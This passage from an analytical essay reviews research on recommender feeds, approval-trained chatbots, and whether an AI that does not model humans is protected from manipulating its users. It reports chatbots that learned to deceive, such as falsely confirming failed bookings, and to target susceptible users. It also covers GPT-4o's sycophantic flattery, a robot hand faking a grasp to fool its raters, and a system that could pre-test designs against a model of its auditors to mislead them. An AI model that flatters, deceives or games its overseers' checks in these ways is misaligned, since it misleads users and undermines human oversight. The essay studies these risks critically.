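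The accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. This gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers, and it did not change as the accounts watched more videos. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and after about 30 videos the sidebar showed almost no far-right suggestions.

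This is strong evidence against the popular claim that YouTube leads people step by step into extremism, at least since the company changed its recommendations in 2019. It is weaker evidence against Russell's hypothesis, because automated accounts have no opinions to change. The histories also came from people who already used YouTube, so if earlier recommendations had shaped their tastes, those tastes would appear in the comparison as their own preferences. And people can become predictable without becoming extreme, for instance by watching only baking videos.

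### Whether feeds change what people think

The largest experiments on political opinions found no measurable effect. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, run with Meta during the 2020 US election, that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Over three months, the chronological feed changed what people saw and substantially reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but did not significantly affect polarization or other political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds or reduced posts from like-minded sources also did not measurably change political opinions.

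With samples this large, the researchers would probably have noticed any sizable effect, but they only tested removing the ranking. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, suspected that removing it might not undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so this team could test both adding and removing the ranking without the company's help. They randomly assigned users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The 4,965 people who finished included some who had to switch and some who kept the feed they already used.

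The table compares those who switched with those who stayed, in percentage points.

| Outcome | After switching to the ranked feed | After switching to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
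| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences after switching to the ranked feed are statistically significant, but none after leaving it are. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events and found that the ranked feed moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change in either group.

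Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more common in the ranked feed and liberal posts about 3 percent more common, while posts from news organizations were less than half as common there. People who switched to the ranked feed started to follow conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. After the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

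This could explain the results at Meta. People who leave a ranked feed keep the accounts it led them to follow, so their political reading may change less than it seems to. It would also fit an earlier experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook altogether became less polarized. However, only about 1,200 participants had started on X's chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar factors but could not rule out differences in personality.

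The experiment is good evidence that a commercial feed changed both what people saw and what they thought. In other respects, it fits Russell's hypothesis less well. Opinions moved in one political direction without becoming more polarized. People on the ranked feed used X more, but the results include no evidence that their new opinions were the reason. The political slant may also reflect the company's decisions, and Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the platform owner's preferences.

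Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that rearranged the ranked feed as it loaded. A language model flagged political posts expressing attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. For a week, the extension moved them down for some users and inserted more of them for others.

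Compared with users whose feeds the extension did not change, users who saw fewer hostile posts ended up about 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up about 2.5 degrees colder. Users who saw more hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness while reading, but not in the survey afterwards. Three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience, so it is unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

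Two degrees is a small change, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that partisan hostility in the United States took about three years to rise that much. They surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, too soon to tell how long the change lasts. Because the researchers chose the posts, the result is evidence about the effect of hostile posts, not of X's own ranking.

The longest of these experiments tried to make feeds less polarizing. Budak, Kamin and Rutherford (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, describe a browser extension that simultaneously reordered people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds with one of five alternative ranking programs. About 17,000 people installed it and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that, over six months around the 2024 election, the programs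 together reduced polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees.

Only two of the five programs individually had a statistically significant effect. One added news stories from a range of credible sources, and the other promoted posts likely to bridge divisions and demoted toxic ones. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence, and people's experience of the platforms got slightly worse. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which probably weakened the effect, since most people use social media on their phones.

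### Whether changing people raises the score

These experiments suggest that feeds can shift political attitudes a little. It is harder to find out whether a company gains from the shift, because a hostile post may get clicks regardless of what it does to the reader afterwards. To test this, researchers could give two groups different feeds for several months and then show both groups the same posts. Any difference in clicks on those posts would come from changes in the people. None of these research teams made that comparison.

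Piccardi and colleagues measured little gain in engagement from polarization. They found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when they removed or added hostile posts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. The accounts conflict, but both imply a small effect. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

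The less polarizing programs that Budak and colleagues tested reduced daily use of Facebook by about 22 seconds per person and of Reddit by about 12 seconds, but increased use of X by about 19 seconds. The researchers don't know why the platforms differed. If polarized users were always worth more to a platform, use of X should have fallen too, unless people liked the rearranged posts enough to offset the drop.

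A recommender increased people's use of a video platform after a campaign meant to reduce it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in 2022, the platform promoted clips in which celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, its ranking program added a small bonus to these clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m., until the user had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others.

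Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent in the group with the bonus, and total use rose by 2.18 percent. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher. Recommendations had also shifted away from books, cars and farming and toward games, anime and sports, which often appear in the feeds of people who like celebrity videos.

Luo and colleagues think the program had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn how much those users liked them. They think the campaign supplied the missing data and the program then adjusted its recommendations. If so, the program was learning about tastes that people already had, which would not be manipulation. The researchers could not inspect the program, so they inferred this explanation from the pattern of results. Viewing of live streams, which the program does not select, did not increase, and this supports their explanation.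 But users also became more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind, and the researchers cannot fully rule out that the celebrities had been good advertising for the platform.

The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change. About 18 percent of users in the group with the bonus received a sleep reminder, compared with 2 percent of the others. To produce the effect, one clip of under thirty seconds would have had to nearly double late-night use among the people who saw it because of the campaign.

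Even so, this experiment comes closer than the others to showing how a recommender's score can depend on its effect on users. A temporary change in what people saw led to new behavior, and the evidence suggests that the program learned from that behavior and that people used it more as a result. Luo and colleagues measured only behavior, so the experiment does not show whether anyone's wishes or beliefs changed. A test that ended with the campaign would have missed most of what happened.

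### What companies select for

Companies can select for slow effects on users only by measuring over longer periods, and they have been moving in that direction for some time. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how YouTube switched its main target from clicks to watch time and session length around 2011 and 2012. YouTube may have switched because targeting clicks favored misleading titles and thumbnails, while people who kept watching were more likely to be satisfied. It may also have switched because longer sessions left room for more advertisements.

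*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes work by engineers at Pinterest, a site where people collect images. They would like to optimize for whether people come back, but this is difficult to do directly because data on returns are sparse and arrive late, and it is hard to tell which recommendation led someone to return. Reinforcement learning could in principle handle long delays, but it needs a great deal of data and would have to choose among an enormous number of images.

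The engineers therefore looked for behavior within a single visit that predicts whether someone will return. They studied people who had been active on no more than one day in each of the past two weeks. About 4 percent of them became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and exploring long chains of related images predicted this increase well. After the engineers adjusted for how many images each person had seen, people who skimmed many topics were less likely to become more active.

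The new reward gives a recommendation credit for what the user does during the rest of the visit, with later actions counting less, so the program looks ahead by minutes rather than months. But Pinterest ran A/B tests, which found improvements in engagement and retention, and it now uses the method in its main feed, search and notifications. The tests form an outer loop with a longer horizon than the program's. A similar arrangement led myopic learners to change their own future data in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

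Some large platforms therefore select their programs by how much people keep using the platform over the long term. It is unknown whether this favors programs that shape people's tastes or only programs that match them. Wang and colleagues' evidence for their choice of predictors is also correlational, and people who save a lot of images may have been keener on Pinterest to begin with.

### Chatbots trained on approval

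Chatbots have learned from huge amounts of human writing and can discuss what people believe and feel. Because they have a model of people, they can show what happens when training rewards such a system for getting a favorable reaction, but not what a system without that model would do.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained fairly small language models to win approval from users simulated by another language model. The chatbots offered emotional support, gave advice, made bookings and answered political questions. The models reliably learned bad behavior where it could win approval. Some encouraged users in harmful habits such as taking drugs, and some told users that a failed booking had succeeded.

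The false booking confirmations are manipulation for the same reason the robot hand's fake grasp is. Users approve of the chatbot because of a false belief, and their approval makes the chatbot more likely to give false confirmations again.

In another test, only 2 percent of the users responded well to manipulation. The chatbots learned to recognize and manipulate these users while behaving normally with everyone else. Their model of people mattered here, because manipulating everyone would have annoyed the other users and lost more approval than it gained from the 2 percent.

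Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training and using another language model to filter out bad examples. These measures sometimes helped, but sometimes the manipulation became subtler. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often failed to detect the manipulation. The researchers had designed some of the simulated users to be easy to win over, so the experiment does not estimate how often real people would reward such behavior.

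A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company started to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

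The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give ChatGPT's answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that people's ratings can favor agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI compared the new version with the old one in A/B tests, and the small number of people who tried it seemed to like it. Routine automated evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead.

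The model had already acquired its sycophancy in training before the A/B tests, whose results then counted in favor of releasing it. Neither the user ratings nor the tests recorded why people liked the answers, so both could reward flattery as readily as good advice. This supports the claim that a company's own process selected a behavior because of how users reacted to it, although the account comes from OpenAI itself, which had changed several things at once. OpenAI did not report whether users' beliefs changed. If a user came to believe that a bad business plan was brilliant because the chatbot praised it, and gave the answer a thumbs-up for that reason, that would be manipulation.

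### Training for persuasion and knowing the individual

If manipulation depended mainly on understanding the person, a chatbot should persuade people much better when it knows who they are. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the gain from this knowledge with the gain from training on results. Nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far the conversations moved participants' opinions on a scale from 0 to 100.

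To train on results, the researchers used records of earlier conversations to build a reward model that predicted how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote several possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. To personalize replies, the researchers gave the chatbot information about the person, such as demographic details and initial opinion, or trained it on conversations that used such information.

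Across all their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that further training could make a model up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness added about 2.3 points to the shift in opinion with openly available models, and less with commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively. Personalization added only about 0.4 points.

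Other studies disagree about how much personalization helps. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested single messages written by GPT-4 on more than 8,000 people and found no significant advantage in tailoring them to the reader. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a larger benefit in short debates with 900 participants. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64 percent of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Without that information, it did not do significantly better than human debaters. The first study is much larger, but a debate may offer more chances to use personal information.

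Persuasion is not always manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive models tended to make many factual claims, which can be good reasons to change one's mind. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A false claim is not a good reason, even if it looks like one, and a process that rewards only the change in opinion does not favor true claims over equally persuasive false ones.

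This reward model, like the one that trained the robot hand, is a human model in the broad sense, though it does not need information about who the person is. The researchers could have tested the replies on people instead, but that would have required many more conversations. Even then, the chatbots would have drawn on everything they had learned about how people argue and what tends to convince them. A behaviorist genie would have to do without that general knowledge as well, so the small benefit from personalization does not show how persuasive the genie could become.

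## Whether not modeling people protects a genie's users from manipulation

The argument that a behaviorist genie could not manipulate its users has four premises:

1. Manipulating people takes a good model of them.
2. A genie without such a model therefore lacks the ability to manipulate its users.
3. The genie has no reason to acquire that ability.
4. It can remain without a model of people and still be useful.

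The argument works only if all four hold. A genie that cannot manipulate anyone now offers little protection if it later learns how, or if it is so limited that people use something else.

### The case for leaving people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, argue in detail for AI that does not model people. They distinguish what people would want after reflection from the procedures for finding that out, such as asking people whether they approve of something. They think a system that models people learns to predict the result of the procedure, so it can become very good at winning approval while giving people something they would not want if they understood it.

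Their example is an AGI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The developers are not sure the AGI is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, on data from an invented city. Then they try stranger invented cities, in case it fails on unfamiliar input. Each time it returns a sensible-looking design, with supporting arguments and statistics. The developers must then decide whether to let it plan the real city.

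Kumar and Garrabrant would trust an AGI's transit design more if the AGI had not modeled people. Such a system has information about transit but not about what impresses the people who check its work, so their approval is better evidence that the design is good. A system that does model people may have produced a design that suits its judges instead of its future passengers. The check is then less independent, because the system has information about the judgment that is supposed to test it. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam mark, which increasingly reflects skill at exams instead of knowledge of the subject when a student has only practiced on past papers.

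A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a system that knows nothing about its judges produces 100 designs. Ten are good and look good, 5 are bad but happen to look good, and 85 are visibly bad. Fifteen designs pass the audit, and two thirds of them are good. Now suppose a system that can predict its judges' reactions also produces 10 good designs and 90 bad ones, but makes 60 of the bad ones look good. Seventy designs pass, and only one in seven is good.

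This comparison assumes that the second system aims at approval. A system that aimed to inform its judges could use the same understanding of people to write a clearer report. But the developers would then have to trust that they had given it that aim, which is one of the things they wanted the audit to check.

The other argument about manipulation concerns mistakes. Developers may well build something slightly different from what they intended, so they want designs close to the intended one to be safe too. Kumar and Garrabrant think that a system with accurate models of people is very close to one that uses those models to manipulate them. With such models, a system could infer what errors its overseers might make, which loopholes they might overlook and how they would respond to its behavior.

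A related bug occurred while OpenAI was training its GPT-2 language model on people's ratings. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. It did not manipulate anyone, but the harm depended on what it had learned about the raters' preferences, whereas the same error in a chess program would only have made the program lose.

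Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models does not make an audit fully independent. If developers see a flaw in a design, they will probably reject it, debug the system and try again. Over many rounds, this process favors designs whose flaws the developers fail to see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than when the system itself optimizes for approval, because the system's optimization happens more often, but they do not estimate how much weaker.

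Garrabrant later told Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, that the essay had left out what he now considered the strongest reason. He still thought that modeling people was close to manipulating them, but mainly in the sense that overseers would struggle to tell the two apart. He suggested that with twenty years of serious work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that thinks about people to manipulate them from one that does so for legitimate reasons. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone, even though it would exclude much harmless thinking.

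This is a better argument for the ban because it does not assume that every system with a human model is dangerous. But it requires a way to tell what a system's internal computation is about. Garrabrant compared this to testing whether a credit-scoring program's internal activity reveals an applicant's race, but expected it to be much harder. He thought it might need a concept of shared information that nobody had yet worked out.

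Even a perfect inspection would catch only manipulation that involves thinking about people. An inspector who looked inside the network that controlled the hovering robot hand might have found only positions and movements, and the raters would still have believed it was grasping the ball.

### Whether manipulation takes a model

Ward states the first premise by listing manipulation and deception among the harmful capabilities that require theory of mind. This is nearly true by definition if deceiving people means intending to give them a false belief. But experiments can test whether a system needs theory of mind to change people's beliefs and choices.

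In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran such a test as a game about three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models or the public's trust in them. The persuader wants the target to choose one proposal and knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five. Learning a certain two of the missing facts would make the persuader's proposal look best to the target, but learning all four would make a different one look best. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and values, then decide which facts to reveal and which to withhold.

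The first target was a program that always chose whatever best served the values assigned to it. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. In later experiments, people took its place, at first with assigned values and then with their own. The persuader either saw the target's knowledge and values on the screen or had to ask about them. The table shows the success rates of human persuaders and of o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

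| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to discover the program's information and preferences, it did no better than chance. Yet it persuaded about half of the people in the same situation, while asking about their knowledge or values less than once every two games. It mostly gave them a lot of facts. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same conversations would have persuaded the program only 2 percent of the time. They conclude that effective persuasion does not require careful planning around another person's mental states.

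The result is weaker evidence about a genie that knows nothing about people. The human targets may have helped the persuader by saying what they cared about and by accepting its proposal when doing so left them no worse off. Targets with assigned values almost never chose worse than the program would have, so much of this persuasion was harmless. The experiments with human targets were also small, with 18 to 62 games per condition. Most importantly, o3 had learned from a huge amount of human writing. Moore and colleagues suggest that it may connect what people say with what they do by statistical association, without understanding how beliefs cause behavior. A behaviorist genie would also lack most of those associations.

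The experiment therefore counts against the claim that a persuader must work out what the individual thinks. Better evidence against the first premise comes from systems trained by a process that tried out behaviors, recorded their scores and kept the ones that scored well. The robot hand fooled its raters without representing what they believed. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained learned to polarize its simulated users from six counts, and the outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues needed only a ranking of scores.

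Feedback on results can thus replace a model of people, so the first premise holds only for a manipulator that has to succeed without practice. The second premise, that the genie lacks a good model of people, then needs the added condition that neither the genie nor anything that selects among its versions learns from repeated trials on people.

### How many trials a genie gets

A defender of the genie can reply that it might meet this condition in practice, because it may carry out only a few tasks for a few people, while click counters learn from millions of readers. Information theory gives a rough way to compare how much each can learn.

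One bit of information is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. Picking the best of N versions of a system supplies at most

log₂ N

bits, because it does no more than single out one version. For 20 redesigns this is about 4.3 bits. The limit is the same whether the developers make all 20 versions at once and choose their favorite, or redesign after each rejection and stop at the first version that passes. It covers only what their verdicts convey, not any explanations that go with them.

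By contrast, each record of whether a reader clicked can supply up to one bit. It supplies less if clicks are rare, because "no click" is then the expected result. At Upworthy's average click rate of 1.39 percent, one showing supplies at most about 0.11 bits, but a million showings can supply more than 100,000. These figures are upper limits on what the records reveal about how to influence readers, since much of the information will be noise or concern other things.

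The difference is large enough to rule out some kinds of manipulation. Suppose a trick works only if a design has 20 particular features, each of which appears in half of random designs. About one design in a million has them all. Twenty random attempts would have about a 1 in 52,000 chance of including such a design, while a million attempts would have about a 60 percent chance.

The same arithmetic supports Kumar and Garrabrant's view that an audit's outer loop is weaker than optimization inside the system. A genie with an accurate model of its auditors could test a million designs on the model and show the auditors only the most convincing one. That would apply about 20 bits of selection before anyone saw a design, and the first design the auditors saw would have a 60 percent chance of containing the trick.

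However, four bits are enough to pick out one possibility in sixteen. If one design in sixteen is misleading in a way that makes it look better than every honest design, the best-looking of 20 will be misleading with a probability of

1 − (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 0.72.

With a single design, the probability would be only about 6 percent. Simple ways of misleading people may well be this common. A transit proposal that leaves out how long passengers wait at night will look better than one that includes it, and a system might leave it out just because nobody asked for it. In the two-schedule example, a single bit was enough to select the provocative schedule.

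Developers can also let in more information than the number of versions suggests. If they compare each new version with the best so far and build the next one on the winner, the 19 comparisons among 20 versions can supply up to 19 bits. A mark out of ten can supply up to 3.3 bits each time. Written comments can supply far more, and the developers who read them understand people. If the auditors praise a friendly summary, the next version's summary will probably be friendlier, even though the genie has no concept of friendliness.

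The known cases also don't all involve huge numbers of human judgments. The person who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip spent less than an hour choosing between clips. At one choice every three seconds and at most one bit per choice, that is at most 1,200 bits. Teaching a robot hand to only look as if it is grasping a ball is probably no harder. The reply therefore holds up well for elaborate manipulation by a genie that gets very little feedback, but poorly for simple tricks.

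### Whether a genie would stay ignorant and still be useful

The third premise, that the genie has no reason to learn to manipulate, is false whenever its score depends on how people react. Understanding people would then raise its score, even if its designers had deleted its model of them. If the genie can learn new subjects in general, it may also be able to rebuild that model. According to Arbital, a stable exclusion would therefore need an AI that does not want to model the forbidden subject, not just one that currently doesn't.

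The premise is more plausible for a genie that works only on physical science. Shah mostly accepted that such a system, if somewhat more capable than people, could not successfully turn on them, because it would have too little information about them. He was much less confident about a system far beyond human ability, because if it had goals, it might seek more resources. That would give it a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it, and it could learn quickly.

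Developers may also unknowingly give a system a reason to influence people. Krueger and colleagues warn that if developers do not know which features of a learning algorithm keep an incentive hidden, a seemingly harmless change to the algorithm can reveal it. Developers would have to recheck the third premise after each such change.

The fourth premise is about usefulness. Kumar and Garrabrant give theorem proving and manufacturing with atomic precision as examples of tasks that have little to do with people, but find it unclear how success at them would lead to a good future. Most useful tasks involve people. A transit system, for example, is hard even to specify without saying something about its passengers. If developers try to write out exactly what they want, they usually forget things they care about, and if they leave the AI to work out what they mean, it has to model them. The world-model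 theorems also imply that agents that can pursue many goals that depend on people's reactions must encode those reactions somewhere.

Some tasks clearly need no model of people. Shah mentioned predicting the shapes of proteins, as DeepMind's AlphaFold does, and Garrabrant mentioned playing Go. But Shah would bet against anyone training an AI to reason well about science in general without having it learn from people, because learning from human examples is so much easier. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves think that an AI trained on human text and video is much more likely to develop a human model than one trained in a virtual world. Keeping an AI strictly ignorant of people would therefore mean giving up the material that gives today's language models most of their knowledge.

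Shah's main objection is that a ban on human models also gives up much of people's oversight of how a system reasons. If developers score a system only on its results, such as whether it predicted a protein's shape correctly, those results may contain almost no information about people. If they also judge its reasoning steps, their judgments will reflect how people think, and the system will learn some of this. Shah guessed that judging the steps might increase the information about people tenfold for a physics system, though he said he had made the number up. It would make almost no difference for a sales system, because the task already involves people so heavily.

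A system scored only on results could achieve them through reasoning that its developers don't understand. Garrabrant acknowledged this risk and compared the training to running evolution until good reasoning appears. The risk is especially relevant to manipulation, because training on results is how the click counter, the robot hand and the simulated political feed came to influence people. Developers who stop judging a system's reasoning to keep it from modeling people rely more on feedback about results, which can lead a system to manipulate people without such a model.

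Shah and Garrabrant both thought that keeping AI ignorant of people was unlikely to be enough to get humanity safely through the arrival of advanced AI. Shah considered plans that rely on human oversight more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant was not satisfied with either approach and wanted research on both, because they carry different risks and few people were working on AI that doesn't model humans. They agreed more about what to use AI for. Shah favored steering it toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, whether or not it models humans.

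Christiano, in his comment on Arbital's page, judged the loss of usefulness more harshly. He thought people would accept such a large loss only if a very well-coordinated group or world was in charge and all reasonable approaches to controlling AI had failed. He therefore saw no need to think about the idea until more urgent work ran out.

The argument from bugs partly answers Christiano's other objection, that an AI must already have something deeply wrong with it if thinking about people makes it dangerous. Developers may not know that something is wrong, and a system with no knowledge of people could do less damage before they find out. But this supports the ban only as a backup, and Christiano's point about how much usefulness the ban sacrifices still stands. Developers are unlikely to accept that loss for a backup unless the task needs little knowledge of people.

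### Four genies

How well a genie's ignorance of people protects its users depends on how their reactions get back to it. Suppose a city wants a genie to plan its bus routes and lets it know where and when people travel, but nothing about what they think. The table describes four ways to set this up, with invented numbers. The last column shows the most information the genie could get from people's responses.

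| Genie | How the city judges its work | Responses from people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | A formula for average travel time | None | 0 bits |
| Repeatedly redesigned | Auditors choose among 20 versions | One choice | 4.3 bits |
| Rated by users | Users approve or reject each plan | 10,000 ratings | 10,000 bits |
| Long-running | How many residents take the bus each day | 100,000 residents for a year | 36.5 million bits |

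The one-shot genie has no incentive to change what anyone believes, even if it understands people very well, because changing beliefs through its plan would not affect its score. Ignorance of people protects users if the developers have made a mistake, for example if the genie is pursuing something other than the formula. This ignorance also does little harm to the genie's performance, since the task is mostly arithmetic. Krueger and colleagues note that training a system offline, where its outputs cannot affect its data, is a common way to hide incentives to change people, but a fragile one if developers do not understand why it works.

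The city would also have to keep people's reactions out of the formula. Suppose the formula relies on a simulation of passengers who can misread a map. The genie might find that a confusing map keeps some of them at home during rush hour, which shortens the average trip for everyone else. The simulation would be a model of people, even though it sits outside the genie, and the genie could learn to exploit it over millions of tries without involving a real person. The limit of zero bits would then mean little. The city should also ask only for routes and times, without a persuasive report. It should not adjust the formula and run the genie again whenever officials dislike a plan, because doing that repeatedly would turn it into the redesigned genie.

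Not modeling people gives users much more protection with the redesigned genie. If the genie had a model of its auditors, it could use it to test each design in advance and show them only the most convincing ones. Without a model, a misleading design has to arise by accident and then be chosen from among 20. The audit therefore protects reasonably well against elaborate deception, but not against a report that leaves out the night buses.

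To protect users from simple omissions as well, the city could limit the number of redesigns and keep the auditors' comments out of the genie's training. It could also have new auditors, who have seen none of the earlier versions, check the final one. This helps if the first auditors had peculiar tastes, but the new ones may overlook the same things. Timing the buses in a trial run would be a better test, because the genie's presentation cannot affect the measured times.

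Ignorance of people does much less to protect users of the genie that learns from ratings. It keeps the genie from working out a deception before its first plan, but 10,000 ratings can teach the genie a lot about what people approve of. They may also give it the kind of implicit model that the ban is meant to exclude. And the city loses its independent audit, because the genie has already trained on the kind of judgment the audit would use.

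The only sure way to prevent manipulation by this route is to stop training on approval. If the city will not do that, it could ask people to rate a plan after a month of riding the buses, when they know how long they waited, rather than after reading a proposal. It could also base part of the score on measured waiting times and have people other than the raters do the final check. These steps make it harder to earn a good rating by creating a false impression, but ratings could still reward changes in what people expect.

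The long-running genie has the most chances to learn what changes people's behavior. Suppose it also writes the messages on the city's travel app. It may find that more people take the bus after exaggerated warnings about traffic jams, and so send more of these warnings, even though nothing in it represents worry. If residents come to believe that the roads are much worse than they are, the genie has manipulated them under the working definition. A ban on modeling minds would make the genie slower to find such a message and less able to tailor it to each resident, but a year of daily responses would still give it enough time to find one.

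In this case, the city has several routes to manipulation to block. It could stop the genie from learning from ridership after release, or score each day separately so that lasting changes in people's beliefs add nothing to the score. Daily scoring would still reward a false warning that raises ridership the same day, so the city should not let the genie word messages at all. The city would also have to avoid choosing between versions by their yearly ridership, because that comparison would favor whichever version had changed residents in ways that most increased ridership.

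Even then, the routes and timetables could gradually change what people want, and the genie can't penalize such changes without a model of the user, which it lacks. Someone other than the genie would have to ask residents what they believe about the roads and compare the answers with actual traffic, and would need the authority to switch the genie off.
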